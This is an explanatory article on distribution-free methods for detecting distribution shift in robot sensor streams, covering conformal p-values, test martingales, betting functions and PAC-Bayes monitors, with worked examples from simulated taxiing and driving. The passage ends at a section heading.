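# Conformal and other distribution-free methods for detecting distribution shift in robot sensor streams

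## What must a monitor decide when it never sees the outcome?

A robot's learned software usually works well on sensor readings like those in its training set and much less predictably on others. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the probability distribution of the readings a robot meets in use, such as camera images, depth maps or gripper forces, and that of its training readings. Distribution-shift detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that studies how to notice such differences. A *monitor* is a program that runs beside the robot's own software, checks the readings and raises an alarm if it detects a shift.

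The hard part of monitoring is limiting how often the monitor raises false alarms without a mathematical model of the readings, which nobody has for camera images. Most of the methods described here rest on *conformal prediction*, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) presents as a way to put rigorous error bounds on any predictive model with minimal assumptions about the data. A competing family of methods uses PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), which limit a learned model's error on new data based on its error on the training data.

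### One camera, three questions

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty a monitor faces with a simulated aircraft that taxis down a runway by camera. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from each image how far the plane is from the centre line, and a feedback controller steers to reduce that distance. TaxiNet's training images all come from between 8 am and noon. In tests between 5 and 10 pm, the plane consistently failed to get down the runway after about 6:20. Yet the images from just after 5 pm look very much like those from earlier in the day. So for a while the plane still taxis successfully as the light changes, and no single image looks wrong.

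A *run* is one trip down the runway (also called an episode, rollout or trajectory in papers). Someone who sees only the camera feed could ask whether the current image is unusual, whether the distribution of images has changed, and whether the run will fail.

Out-of-distribution inputs, shifts and failures raise separate questions, though the field's vocabulary encourages treating them as one. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) complain that "out-of-distribution" has no generally agreed definition and that authors often leave its meaning implicit. Here, an *out-of-distribution input* is a single input, such as one image, that the training distribution would produce rarely or never. A shift concerns the source of all the images, and a failure is an event on the runway.

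An unusual image, a distribution shift and a failed run don't always occur together. At ten in the morning, the sun may bounce off a puddle and wash out half the frame. The image is unusual, but mornings have always had puddles, so the distribution hasn't shifted, and the plane may well roll on undisturbed. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) point out in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* that a whole environment can likewise be extremely unlikely and still harmless. At a quarter past five, a real shift is under way, but every image looks ordinary. Sinha and colleagues give an even clearer example, a pedestrian detector that its makers install in a country where more people walk. Any one street scene could have come from the old country, and only the proportions of different scenes have changed. A run can also fail without a shift, since a model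 may do badly on rare inputs that its finite training set hardly covered.

Whether an image even counts as unusual depends on how the detector scores it. Many detectors take a network trained for another task and score an image by how far its internal features lie from those of the training images, or by how uncertain the network's prediction is. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither score addresses whether the image came from a different distribution. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A feature-distance score separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked dog gets a stranger score than a randomly picked familiar image, so random scoring would give 0.5. The network's training had not required features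 that distinguish cats from dogs. By the same reasoning, a network trained only to locate a centre line may not represent the fading light clearly.

### Why one odd reading proves little

Luo and colleagues call it arguably impossible to make a claim about a distribution without several samples. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose one training image in a thousand has glare as bad as the puddle's. Each taxiing run in their data yields about thirty images, so the plane will meet such an image on average once in 33 runs with nothing having changed. When it turns up, either something rare has happened under the old distribution or something common has happened under a new one. A single image cannot separate the two. Frequency can: glare in five of the next six runs would be hard to put down to luck. (Thirty glaring images from *one* run would not do the job, because images taken seconds apart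 share the same sun and the same puddle.)

The answers are also useful to different people at different times. A warning about one unusual image is useful during the run, perhaps within a fraction of a second, if the robot has something safer to fall back on. Evidence of a shift builds up over many runs, and Luo and colleagues state that their method should not trigger an intervention in the middle of a run. It is meant to inform decisions about the next deployments, such as whether to ground the fleet after five o'clock or retrain the network with evening images.

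A monitor can detect a failure as it happens, or predict it early enough for the robot to stop, for example before a drifting aircraft reaches the grass. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that is meant to detect failures, and states that predicting them is outside its scope. Farid and colleagues build a failure predictor for a drone, which can then halt before it hits an obstacle that its camera cannot yet see.

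### Why not simply watch the outcomes?

The natural alternative is a monitor of outcomes, which tracks how runs ended or how far the software's predictions were from the truth.

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) detects shift from the cost of each run, which it assumes the robot can measure once the run is over. The paper defends this assumption as mild because a drone's depth sensor records how close it came to an obstacle, and a gripper's camera or force sensor registers whether it is holding the object. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) monitors a model's error against true labels, which may arrive immediately or later in batches. Both methods have the advantage of ignoring changes that do not hurt performance, so an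 alarm is evidence that performance has dropped.

Such an alarm may come too late. Luo and colleagues give the example of a bolt that loosens over weeks but still holds until it falls out. The success rate would stay perfect for weeks and then collapse. A well-designed robot can make this worse because it compensates for the errors of its parts, which hides them until it can no longer compensate. On the evening runway, the record of successful runs would have shown no problem until shortly before 6:20 or so, and the first failure in it would have been a plane leaving the runway.

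A monitor may also have no outcomes to read. TaxiNet's training labels came from the simulator's own record of where the plane was. An aircraft with an equally exact record in service would have little need for a camera to find the centre line. Luo and colleagues add that people may be unable to assess every run of a large fleet afterwards. Outside robotics, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) mentions loan defaults that surface only months after the lending decision. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) gives the example of healthcare, where labels are expensive and sometimes do not exist yet because the model predicts a future event.

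Monitors that read only inputs are therefore of interest. They can raise an alarm before anything has gone wrong, but the shift they detect may not matter to the model's performance. Leest and colleagues stress that detecting a shift does not show how it affects performance, and *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) likewise criticizes traditional shift tests because they cannot tell harmful shifts from benign ones.

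Some methods use known outcomes in the laboratory but not while the robot is working. A *failure predictor* reads only sensors during operation, but building one requires earlier runs whose outcomes are known. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) likewise uses past successes and failures to set its alarm thresholds.

### Two errors, and a number for surprise

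A monitor raises a *false alarm* when it warns although there is nothing to report, and makes a *missed detection* when it stays silent about something it should have reported. What it should report depends on which of the three questions it is meant to answer. An alarm at half past five, while the planes still taxi safely, is correct for a shift detector but false for a failure predictor, because Farid and colleagues count any warning during a run that ends in success as false. They count a failure as missed only if no warning precedes it. Podkopaev and Ramdas would also call the half-past-five alarm false if the model's error had not yet risen beyond a tolerance fixed in advance. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the designers counted as a false alarm.

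The period over which false alarms are counted also matters. At thirty images a run, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate *per image* produces on average one false alarm every three or four runs. For a monitor that runs continuously, Luo and colleagues, like Podkopaev and Ramdas, use a stricter definition: the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs, must stay below a chosen limit.

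Missed detections are harder to bound. No useful test can guarantee finding every shift within a given number of readings, because some shifts are too small to detect reliably in that much data. A guarantee against misses must specify which kinds of change or event it covers, and the methods here use recorded outcomes for this.

Many of these guarantees rely on a *p-value*, which is the probability, if nothing has changed, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. They require the p-value to be valid, which means that if nothing has changed, the probability that it is at or below τ is at most τ, for every threshold τ between 0 and 1. A monitor that checks once and raises an alarm if p ≤ 0.01 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. A p-value of 0.01 does *not* mean there is a 99% chance of a shift, because that chance depends on how common shifts are, which the p-value doesn't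 measure.

### Independent, or merely exchangeable

A calculation that assumes nothing has changed needs a definition of unchanged data. A strict definition is that all readings are *independent* draws from one distribution, meaning that knowing some of the readings does not alter the probabilities for the rest. Conformal methods need only a weaker condition, *exchangeability*, which means that every reordering of the sequence is equally probable.

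Exchangeable data are identically distributed but not necessarily independent, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note. For example, suppose an urn holds two red balls and one blue, and we draw all three without replacement. The blue ball can come first, second or third, each with probability 1/3, so the sequence is exchangeable. Each draw on its own has a 2/3 chance of being red, but the draws are not independent, because any draw after the blue ball must be red.

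If a monitor's old and new readings are exchangeable, every ordering of them is equally probable, so the newest is as likely as any other to be the most unusual. Images a camera takes from 5 to 10 pm are not exchangeable, because they get darker as the evening goes on and the reverse order is not equally probable.

### What "distribution-free" covers

An engineer might assume that image brightness follows a bell curve and set the alarm at three standard deviations from the mean. The textbook false-alarm rate of about 0.3% holds only if that assumption is true. A *distribution-free* guarantee doesn't require assuming a particular distribution. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, conformal guarantees hold for data from any distribution, for any fitted model however poor, and for samples of any size, whereas much of classical statistics offers only approximations that improve as the sample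 grows.

A distribution-free guarantee holds for any data distribution, but it still depends on how people gathered the data. Suppose the comparison set has 600 images from 20 runs, and the new image comes from a 21st. Images from the same run resemble one another, so the new one stands out even if nothing has shifted, and exchangeability fails. Luo and colleagues avoid this by taking one random image from each run.

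A distribution-free guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that a monitor detects shifts. An alarm that ignores the camera and sounds with probability 1% on each image has a per-image false-alarm rate of exactly 1% under every distribution, yet it is useless for detecting shifts. Whether a valid monitor ever detects a change such as dusk depends on what it measures, and the guarantee does not help in choosing that measurement.

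Each method in the table starts from one of these assumptions about the data. A *test martingale*, in the second row, is a running tally of evidence against exchangeability.

| Method | What it watches | Which error it bounds | What data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal p-value | One new reading | False alarms, per reading | Normal readings exchangeable with the new one; no outcomes |
| Conformal test martingale | A stream of readings | The chance of ever raising a false alarm | An exchangeable stream; no outcomes |
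| Recency prediction, by Luo and colleagues | A stream with one reading per run | The chance of ever raising a false alarm | Exchangeable runs, in known order; no outcomes |
| Conformal threshold on whole runs | A score for the run so far | False alarms on runs that succeed | Past successful runs exchangeable with the new one; some versions also use failures |
| Risk tracking, by Podkopaev and Ramdas | Error against true labels | The chance of ever raising an alarm while error stays within tolerance | Independent readings with labels, prompt or delayed |
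| PAC-Bayes test on costs, by Farid and colleagues (2021) | The cost of each finished run | False alarms and missed detections of a rise in cost | Independent environments, and a measured cost after every run |
| PAC-Bayes failure predictor, by Farid and colleagues (2022) | Recent sensor readings during a run | False alarms and missed failures | Independent training environments with known outcomes; none in use |

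## How does a conformal p-value judge one sensor reading?

A conformal p-value reduces a whole camera image to one number by ranking it. The monitor measures how odd the image looks and compares the result with how odd some normal images look. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard procedure, *split* or *inductive* conformal anomaly detection, which has five steps:

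1. Divide a collection of normal readings into a training set and a *calibration set* of n readings.
2. Use only the training set to build a *nonconformity score*, a function that gives a reading a higher number the less it resembles the training readings.
3. Score the n calibration readings and keep the scores.
4. Score the new reading and count how many calibration scores are at least as large. If the count is k, the conformal p-value is p = (k + 1)/(n + 1).
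5. Raise an alarm if p is at or below a chosen threshold τ.

Suppose the engineers on the runway record 99 more morning runs and take one random image from each as the calibration set. A new image arrives from another run, and three of the 99 calibration images score at least as high as it does. Its p-value is 4/100, or 0.04, so a monitor with τ = 0.05 raises an alarm and one with τ = 0.01 does not.

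With 99 calibration images, p can only be 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, so an image triggers an alarm at τ = 0.01 only if it outscores all 99. With 98, the smallest possible p would be 1/99, slightly more than 0.01, so the alarm could never sound.

### Why the false-alarm rate holds

The new image's score and the other 99 make a hundred scores. At τ = 0.05, the test raises an alarm when at most five of the hundred, including the new score itself, are at least as large as the new score. At most five of the hundred images can have scores that high. If the images are exchangeable, the new one is as likely as any other to be among them, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5/100.

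The same argument works for any n and τ. At most τ(n + 1) of the n + 1 readings can have a p-value of τ or less, so the new reading is one of them with probability at most τ. Ties only make alarms rarer. If two images tie for fifth place, each has six scores at least as large as its own, and neither sets off the alarm.

The bound holds whatever the score measures, as long as the engineers built the score from the training set alone. If they had also trained it on the calibration images, those images would look more familiar than any new one, and the new image would rank too high. The bound applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over calibration sets. If the 99 calibration images happen to include no odd ones, the false-alarm rate for that particular monitor will be above τ.

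The "+ 1" in the numerator counts the new image. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, leave it out and use p = k/n. With 99 calibration images, their formula gives p = 0 for one normal image in a hundred, so even a threshold of one in a million would give a false-alarm rate of 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain the same correction in permutation tests, where leaving it out can produce a p-value of zero when nothing has changed.

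The slip has little effect on the false-alarm rate at everyday thresholds. Cai and Koutsoukos use 2,040 calibration images in one experiment, and at a threshold of 1% their formula gives a false-alarm rate of 21/2,041, or about 1.03%. The slip matters much more when a method takes the logarithm of p or divides by a power of it, because a single p-value of zero then makes the result infinite. Their own method for combining p-values divides by a power of p.

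### What the score measures

The simplest score is the average distance from the new image to its few nearest neighbours in the training set. Cai and Koutsoukos rule this out for a car's camera because the car would have to store the training images and search them for every frame. They instead train two neural networks, whose weights encode the necessary information from the training set.

One is a *variational autoencoder*, which compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. After training on normal images, it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction can serve as the score. The other network, *deep support vector data description*, is trained to map normal images to points as close as possible to a fixed centre. Its score is the squared distance from that centre, which should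 be larger for unusual images.

A high score does not necessarily mean the distribution has shifted. In a normal simulated drive, Cai and Koutsoukos saw the p-values dip as the car passed a speed-limit sign, which the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. The p-values recovered once the sign was behind the car.

Scores for single images can also miss a shift that shows only in the order of the images. If a camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture, each frame looks normal. A skidding car may also look normal in any single frame. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) therefore scores a window of 16 consecutive frames. It trains a network on normal driving clips that are played at double speed, shuffled, reversed, reversed only in the second half, or left unchanged. The network learns to classify which of these five treatments a clip received, and its error on a new clip is the nonconformity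 score.

This can work for a frozen camera, for example, because a clip of sixteen identical frames stays the same when shuffled or reversed, so the network can only guess. A skid is subtler, and detecting it depends on the assumption that a network trained on normal motion will make more mistakes on abnormal motion. Kaur and colleagues found that the network did make more mistakes, for all five alterations, on recordings of real cars.

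### The price of testing every frame

A camera that delivers 20 images a second produces 72,000 an hour. A monitor that tests every image at τ = 0.01, a false-alarm rate of 1% per image, will average about 720 false alarms an hour when nothing is wrong. Correlation between neighbouring frames doesn't change this average, but it makes the alarms cluster.

A lower threshold would reduce false alarms, but it requires a lot of calibration data. By the *union bound*, the probability of at least one false alarm is no more than the sum of the probabilities for the individual frames. At 72,000 frames per hour, a threshold of 0.01/72,000, or one in 7.2 million, therefore keeps the hourly risk to at most 1%. With n calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so reaching that threshold takes about 7.2 million images.

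That is a hundred hours of footage, and the monitor would sound only for a frame odder than every frame in it. The union bound overstates the amount of data needed only slightly. If one normal hour is like another, the oddest frame in 101 hours has a 1/101 chance of falling in the current hour, so a monitor that sounds whenever a frame is odder than all those in the previous hundred hours has a false-alarm rate of about 1% per hour. With the 2,040 images that Cai and Koutsoukos had, a monitor that sounded only when a frame was odder than all of them would still raise about 35 false alarms an hour.

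Statisticians often handle large numbers of tests by limiting the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. To keep this rate at or below τ, the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts a batch of m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kτ/m, and flags the readings with the k smallest p-values. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, prove that this limit holds for conformal p-values, on average over calibration sets, provided the normal readings are independent.

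The procedure helps little when the calibration set is small, though. With 2,040 calibration images and τ = 0.01, an hour's batch would produce an alarm only if at least 3,528 frames, or three minutes of footage, outscored every calibration image. The result would also come only after the hour ended. Hennhöfer and colleagues mention versions that decide as readings arrive, but these are even more conservative.

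### Early tests on simulated roads

Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that a monitor relying on one p-value at a time would raise too many false alarms. Their monitor instead combines several p-values into a measure of accumulated evidence, a form of test martingale, and raises an alarm when that measure passes a threshold. They tested the monitor in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

In the first experiment, a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. A neural network estimates the distance from the camera image, and a controller brakes. The simulator, CARLA, has a rain setting from 0 to 100. The training images and the 2,040 calibration images all came from settings of 20 or less. The rain changed only what the camera saw. In one run with heavier rain, the distance estimate was off by almost 11 metres, compared with an average error of about half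 a metre in normal tests, and the car hit the stopped car.

Of 200 test runs, 108 stayed within the familiar range of rain and 92 went beyond it. Cai and Koutsoukos report results for twelve settings of their two detectors. Every setting detected all 92 shifts and raised at most two false alarms in the 108 normal runs. Depending on the setting, the average delay was 12 to 21 frames after the rain level passed 20. At its starting speed, the vehicle would travel between 15 and 29 metres in that time.

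These results are good, but they do not test the conformal guarantee. The thresholds came from a search for settings with an average delay under 25 frames, and the calculation includes no expected false-alarm rate, such as 1%, to compare the results with. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, zero false alarms in 108 runs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of nearly 3% per run.

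Running time also matters on a moving car. Frames arrived every 50 milliseconds, and the network that measures distance from a centre took about 2 milliseconds to process each one. The autoencoder took about 37 milliseconds to produce ten reconstructions and about 75 to produce twenty, so with twenty it was too slow to keep up.

The second experiment used black lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving network. With just 127 calibration images, the detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs with painted lines. These runs all contained an attack, so they can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. The car crashed in 69 of them, so the other 36 alarms would count as false if the detectors were meant to predict crashes.

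Kaur and colleagues later compared this autoencoder detector with their own and two others. Ramakrishna and colleagues' detector checks the code that an autoencoder assigns to an image, and Feng and colleagues' detector measures how things move between frames. The comparison used 27 normal CARLA drives and copies of them in which image-editing software gradually added bad weather or darkness. The table gives each detector's AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

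| Shift | Cai and Koutsoukos | Ramakrishna and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.520 | 0.410 | 0.861 | 0.997 |
| Snow | 0.532 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| Night | 0.509 | 0.956 | 0.751 | 0.989 |

A detector that caught every rainy run in one study performed close to chance on fog, snow and darkness in the other. The comparison calls for some caution because Kaur and colleagues were testing a rival's method, and because one study evaluated whole runs while the other evaluated short windows. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if detection depends on the score. An autoencoder may reconstruct fog very well because fog has little detail.

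Outside robotics, Kaur and colleagues used CODiT to distinguish the walking patterns of people with neurological diseases from those of healthy people. It beat a simpler baseline in most comparisons but did worse on 16-step windows from patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, with an AUROC of 0.686 against the baseline's 0.783.

### Combining p-values from one window

An abnormal clip might look normal under one of CODiT's alterations but is less likely to look normal under many. Kaur and colleagues therefore compute 20 p-values for each window of driving, choosing an alteration at random each time, and combine them by *Fisher's method*. This method sums −2 ln p over all the p-values, so smaller ones contribute more. If the m p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. With 20 such p-values,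 the sum averages 40 and exceeds 55.8 only 5% of the time.

Kaur and colleagues give a proof that the false-alarm rate of the combination stays below the chosen limit. The proof relies on the claim that the 20 p-values are independent, because the method draws the alterations and the calibration windows independently each time. That claim is doubtful because all 20 p-values concern the same window of driving. If that window shows a rare but normal stretch of road, the network may do badly on it whatever the alteration, and all 20 p-values will then be small.

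In the extreme case, the alteration would make no difference and all 20 p-values would be equal. Fisher's sum would then exceed 55.8 whenever their common value fell below 0.248, so a monitor designed for a 5% false alarm rate would raise an alarm on about a quarter of normal windows.

The calibration windows also come from the same drives. Kaur and colleagues built 20 calibration sets, each with one window from each of 13 drives. A single p-value from one of these sets can't be smaller than 1/14, about 0.07. Yet Fisher's formula combines twenty p-values of 1/14 into a value below one in ten million, which is a very strong conclusion to draw from only 13 drives.

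It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Kaur and colleagues found that the average false-alarm rate on real driving clips matched the chosen limit, for limits from 5% to 50%. If the five p-values they combined had been completely dependent, the rate at the 5% limit would have been about 16%, so the dependence must have been fairly mild. However, they used about 862 calibration windows from 34 drives, far more than the 13 windows in the weather experiment, and they did not test limits below 5%, which a robot would usually need.

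### One calibration set for every frame

Even p-values for unrelated images are dependent if the monitor compares them all with the same calibration set, because a very ordinary calibration image makes all the new images look odder. The smallest example has one calibration image and two new ones. Each new image has a 1/2 chance of scoring higher than the calibration image. Both do so exactly when the calibration image has the lowest of the three scores, which has probability 1/3, rather than the 1/4 expected if the two events were independent.

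With 99 calibration images, two new images both get p = 0.01 with probability 1/5,050, about twice what independence would give. Bates and colleagues prove that with n calibration images, the correlation between two such p-values is 1/(n + 2), or 1/101 in this case. These small correlations add up when a monitor combines many p-values, because there are many pairs. Bates and colleagues also show that when there are three times as many new readings as calibration readings, and both numbers are large, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5%.

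They also derive a correction, which *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) writes as a higher alarm threshold. If c is the usual threshold for m new readings, n is the number of calibration readings, and r is the square root of 1 + m/n, the new threshold is cr − 2m(r − 1). For 20 new readings and 99 calibration readings, the threshold rises only from 55.8 to about 57.3. The correction is exact only in the limit of large samples, and it shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows. It still requires the new readings to be independent of each other, so it cannot correct 20 p-values from one window or from 20 consecutive frames.

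CODiT's guarantee covers a sequence of windows only if each new window gets a fresh calibration set, as Kaur and colleagues concede. They reuse one collection of sets because computing fresh ones would take too long, and they expect the average false-alarm rate to be close to the chosen limit or above it.

Later work combined p-values with methods that do not require them to be independent. In *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees*, Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2024) study the same braking and steering systems as Cai and Koutsoukos. Their score measures how much an image differs from a small set of stored training images, so the monitor can also locate the part of the image that looks wrong, such as a cyclist on a road where the training set had only cars. They say that neighbouring frames are often correlated, and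 they combine the p-values in a window using their harmonic mean.

When 20 p-values are all equal, Fisher's method fails, but the harmonic mean equals their shared value and keeps the false-alarm rate correct. The plain harmonic mean does not keep this guarantee under every kind of dependence, although Yang and colleagues state that the method does so without independence. With two p-values under the worst-case dependence, the harmonic mean is 0.05 or below with probability 0.10. A guarantee for all cases therefore needs a correction factor, though p-values from neighbouring frames tend to rise and fall together and are probably closer to the harmless case of equal p-values.

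*Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024) extends CODiT to whole runs by merging the Fisher results from successive windows. The merging methods include several kinds of average and the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of windows and is valid under any dependence between the p-values. But these methods require valid p-values as inputs, so any error in the Fisher step carries over to the merged result.

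Conformal p-values can be independent if the monitor replaces its fixed calibration set with one that grows. In this *online* construction, each reading joins the comparison set as soon as it has received its p-value. Cai and Koutsoukos cite a theorem that conformal p-values are independent, but the theorem is about the online construction. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that independence holds there as long as the readings are exchangeable, no scores tie and the score ignores the order of the readings. This is because the rank of the hundredth reading among the first hundred carries no information about the order in which the other 99 arrived. The drawback is that once a shift begins, the shifted readings join the comparison set too. If the set already includes an hour of dusk images, an image from six o'clock is less likely to receive a low p-value.

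## How does evidence add up over a stream of readings?

Online conformal p-values are independent as long as nothing shifts, so a monitor can multiply the evidence from successive readings. The standard tool for this is a *test martingale*, the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has shifted. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given its past, equals its present value.) If the hypothesis is true, every bet is fair and the gambler is unlikely to get rich, so a large gain in capital is evidence of a shift.

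### Fair bets on p-values

Without a shift, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Before each reading, the gambler chooses a *betting function* f, which sets a payout for every possible p-value. After the reading, the gambler's capital is multiplied by f(p), where p is the new p-value. Payouts cannot be negative, and they must average exactly 1 over the interval from 0 to 1 so that the bet is fair.

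A common choice is the power bet, f(p) = εp^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, f(p) = 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply the capital by 125.

If nothing has shifted, the probability that the gambler's capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. This is *Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. To prove it for c = 100, suppose the gambler stops betting once the capital reaches 100. All the bets are fair, so the expected capital after any number of readings is still 1. Let q be the probability that the capital has reached 100 by then. Those cases contribute at least 100q to the expected capital, and the other cases cannot contribute less than zero, so 100q is at most 1. This holds for any number of readings,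 so a monitor that sounds at 100 has at most a 1% chance of *ever* raising a false alarm.

*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2020) calls the gambler's capital a conformal martingale when the p-values come from the online conformal construction. Vovk breaks ties at random to make the p-values exactly uniform. The p-value of the n-th reading is (a + θb)/n, where a is the number of readings so far with a higher nonconformity score, b is the number with the same score, including the new reading, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1. Later papers, including one Vovk co-wrote, use the term *conformal test martingale* when the capital starts at 1.

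Vovk reports a test on 9,298 handwritten digits from a dataset whose order is known not to be random. The betting capital rose from 1 to 4.7 × 10^18. After he shuffled the digits, which makes them exchangeable, the same betting scheme ended with 0.014.

### Why the gambler may see only the p-values

Vovk points out that if the gambler bets using the full record of the data, in this case the images themselves, and the bets must be fair under every exchangeable distribution, the gambler's capital can never change.

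For example, suppose every image is either light or dark, and after a hundred images the gambler bets that the next one will be dark. "Nothing has shifted" could be true of a camera that nearly always sees darkness or of one that nearly always sees light, and either could by chance have produced those hundred images. A bet that pays more than 1 for a dark image makes money on average with the first camera, so it is not fair. The only payout that is fair for both cameras is 1 whatever the next image is, which just returns the gambler's stake.

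The next p-value is uniform for both cameras as long as the gambler knows only the earlier p-values. The gambler may therefore adapt the bets to past p-values but not to past images. This restriction holds even if the bets are allowed to lose money on average. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that if a monitor used the full record to place such bets and limited false alarms to 1%, it would detect any given change with a probability of at most 1%.

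They also give an example of a score that depends on past readings in the wrong way. It gives 0 to any reading that has occurred before and 1 to any other. On continuous data no reading repeats, so the newest one always ranks as the strangest, even when nothing has shifted.

Ville's bound requires each bet to be fair given the earlier p-values, which a fixed calibration set may not ensure. Hennhöfer and colleagues note this requirement when describing the software package nonconform. Their sample code uses one fixed calibration set, the power bet with ε = 0.5 and an alarm at 100, and they call their plotted results with a fixed set illustrative.

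The caution matters most when the gambler adapts the bets to past p-values. Suppose 2% of normal images, instead of the expected 1%, outscore all 99 calibration images. That excess stays the same for as long as the monitor uses those 99 images, so the gambler will eventually discover it and grow rich although nothing has shifted. If the monitor instead adds every reading to the comparison set, there is no lasting excess.

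### What a quiet period costs

When nothing shifts, the expected capital stays at 1 but the typical capital shrinks, because a few runs with very large capital keep the average up. For the power bet with ε = 0.5, the natural logarithm of the capital changes on average by ln 0.5 + 0.5, or about −0.19, per reading, so the capital typically falls by about 18% each time.

Suppose the runway monitor takes one random image from each run, as Luo and colleagues do, and has collected enough morning images to give p-values as small as 0.01. After 100 quiet runs, the capital is typically about 4 × 10^−9. Raising it to 100 then takes 15 images with p = 0.01, instead of the three needed with no quiet runs beforehand. After 1,000 quiet runs, it takes about 123. Vovk describes this loss as necessary to have any chance of detecting a shift.

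The losses can even disable the monitor. After about 3,900 quiet readings, the capital is typically so small that standard computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and no later payout can raise it. In *Betting on Moments*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) advises adding up the logarithms of the payouts, which avoids the rounding without otherwise changing the method.

A p-value of zero, which can occur if the formula leaves out the "+ 1", has the opposite effect. The power bet then makes the capital infinite, and no later loss can reduce it. Random tie-breaking in the online formula makes a p-value of exactly zero practically impossible.

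### Gentler and more varied bets

The best choice of ε depends on the shift, which nobody knows in advance. One remedy is to split the starting capital among many values of ε and add up the results. The sum is still a test martingale because each part is one. On the handwritten digits, Vovk reports 2.2 × 10^10 for an even split, compared with 4.7 × 10^18 for a scheme that also lets the gambler change ε and skip betting on some readings.

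*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler scheme called the Simple Jumper. The gambler has three accounts. One bets on small p-values and multiplies its money by 1.5 − p, one bets on large p-values and multiplies its money by 0.5 + p, and the third does not bet. Before each reading, the gambler takes 1% out of every account and splits the total equally among the three.

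No p-value can multiply the capital by more than 1.5, so even p = 0 does no harm. The drawback is that the capital needs at least 12 readings to grow from 1 to 100, but it shrinks much less in quiet periods than with the power bet. The account that does not bet loses less than 0.7% per reading, so after 1,000 readings the total capital is still at least about 0.0004. With the power bet, it would typically be around 10^−84.

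The Simple Jumper misses some shifts because it bets only on p-values being mostly low or mostly high. For example, suppose a failing camera alternates between glaring images and black ones. An autoencoder may reconstruct the glare badly and the black frames almost perfectly, so the p-values jump between 0.01 and 0.99. An account that bets on low p-values then multiplies its capital by 1.49 and then by 0.51, so it loses 24% on each pair of images. An account that bets on high p-values loses the same percentage.

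Hallberg Szabadváry adds bets for such cases using *Legendre polynomials*, a standard family of curves with increasing numbers of bends. The straight line in this family gives the Simple Jumper's bets. The next curve gives payouts of 1 + ε(6p² − 6p + 1), which for positive ε are highest when p is near 0 or 1. With ε = 0.5, each of the camera's images would multiply the capital by about 1.47. In a simulation whose p-values clustered at both ends but averaged one half, the Simple Jumper lost capital, while the curved bets made it grow exponentially.

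Combining several curves can detect more complicated shifts, but a gambler who keeps an account for every combination has to divide the capital among many accounts. Four curves with five stakes each make 625 accounts, so after a shift the best one receives only 1/625 of the capital that the gambler redistributes at each step. Hallberg Szabadváry instead runs a separate small jumper for each curve and uses its average stake, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of curves. In his simulation with three curves, this performed almost as well as the full set of accounts. His methods are available in the Python package online-cp.

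He recommends averaging over five redistribution rates, from 0.01% to 100% per reading, when the speed of the shift is unknown. At 100%, the bets for and against always cancel, so a fifth of the starting capital stays fixed and the total cannot fall below 0.2. This floor does little to speed up an alarm, because the fixed part never grows and the other four must still make all the gains needed to reach 100 from their current values.

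### Starting the game again

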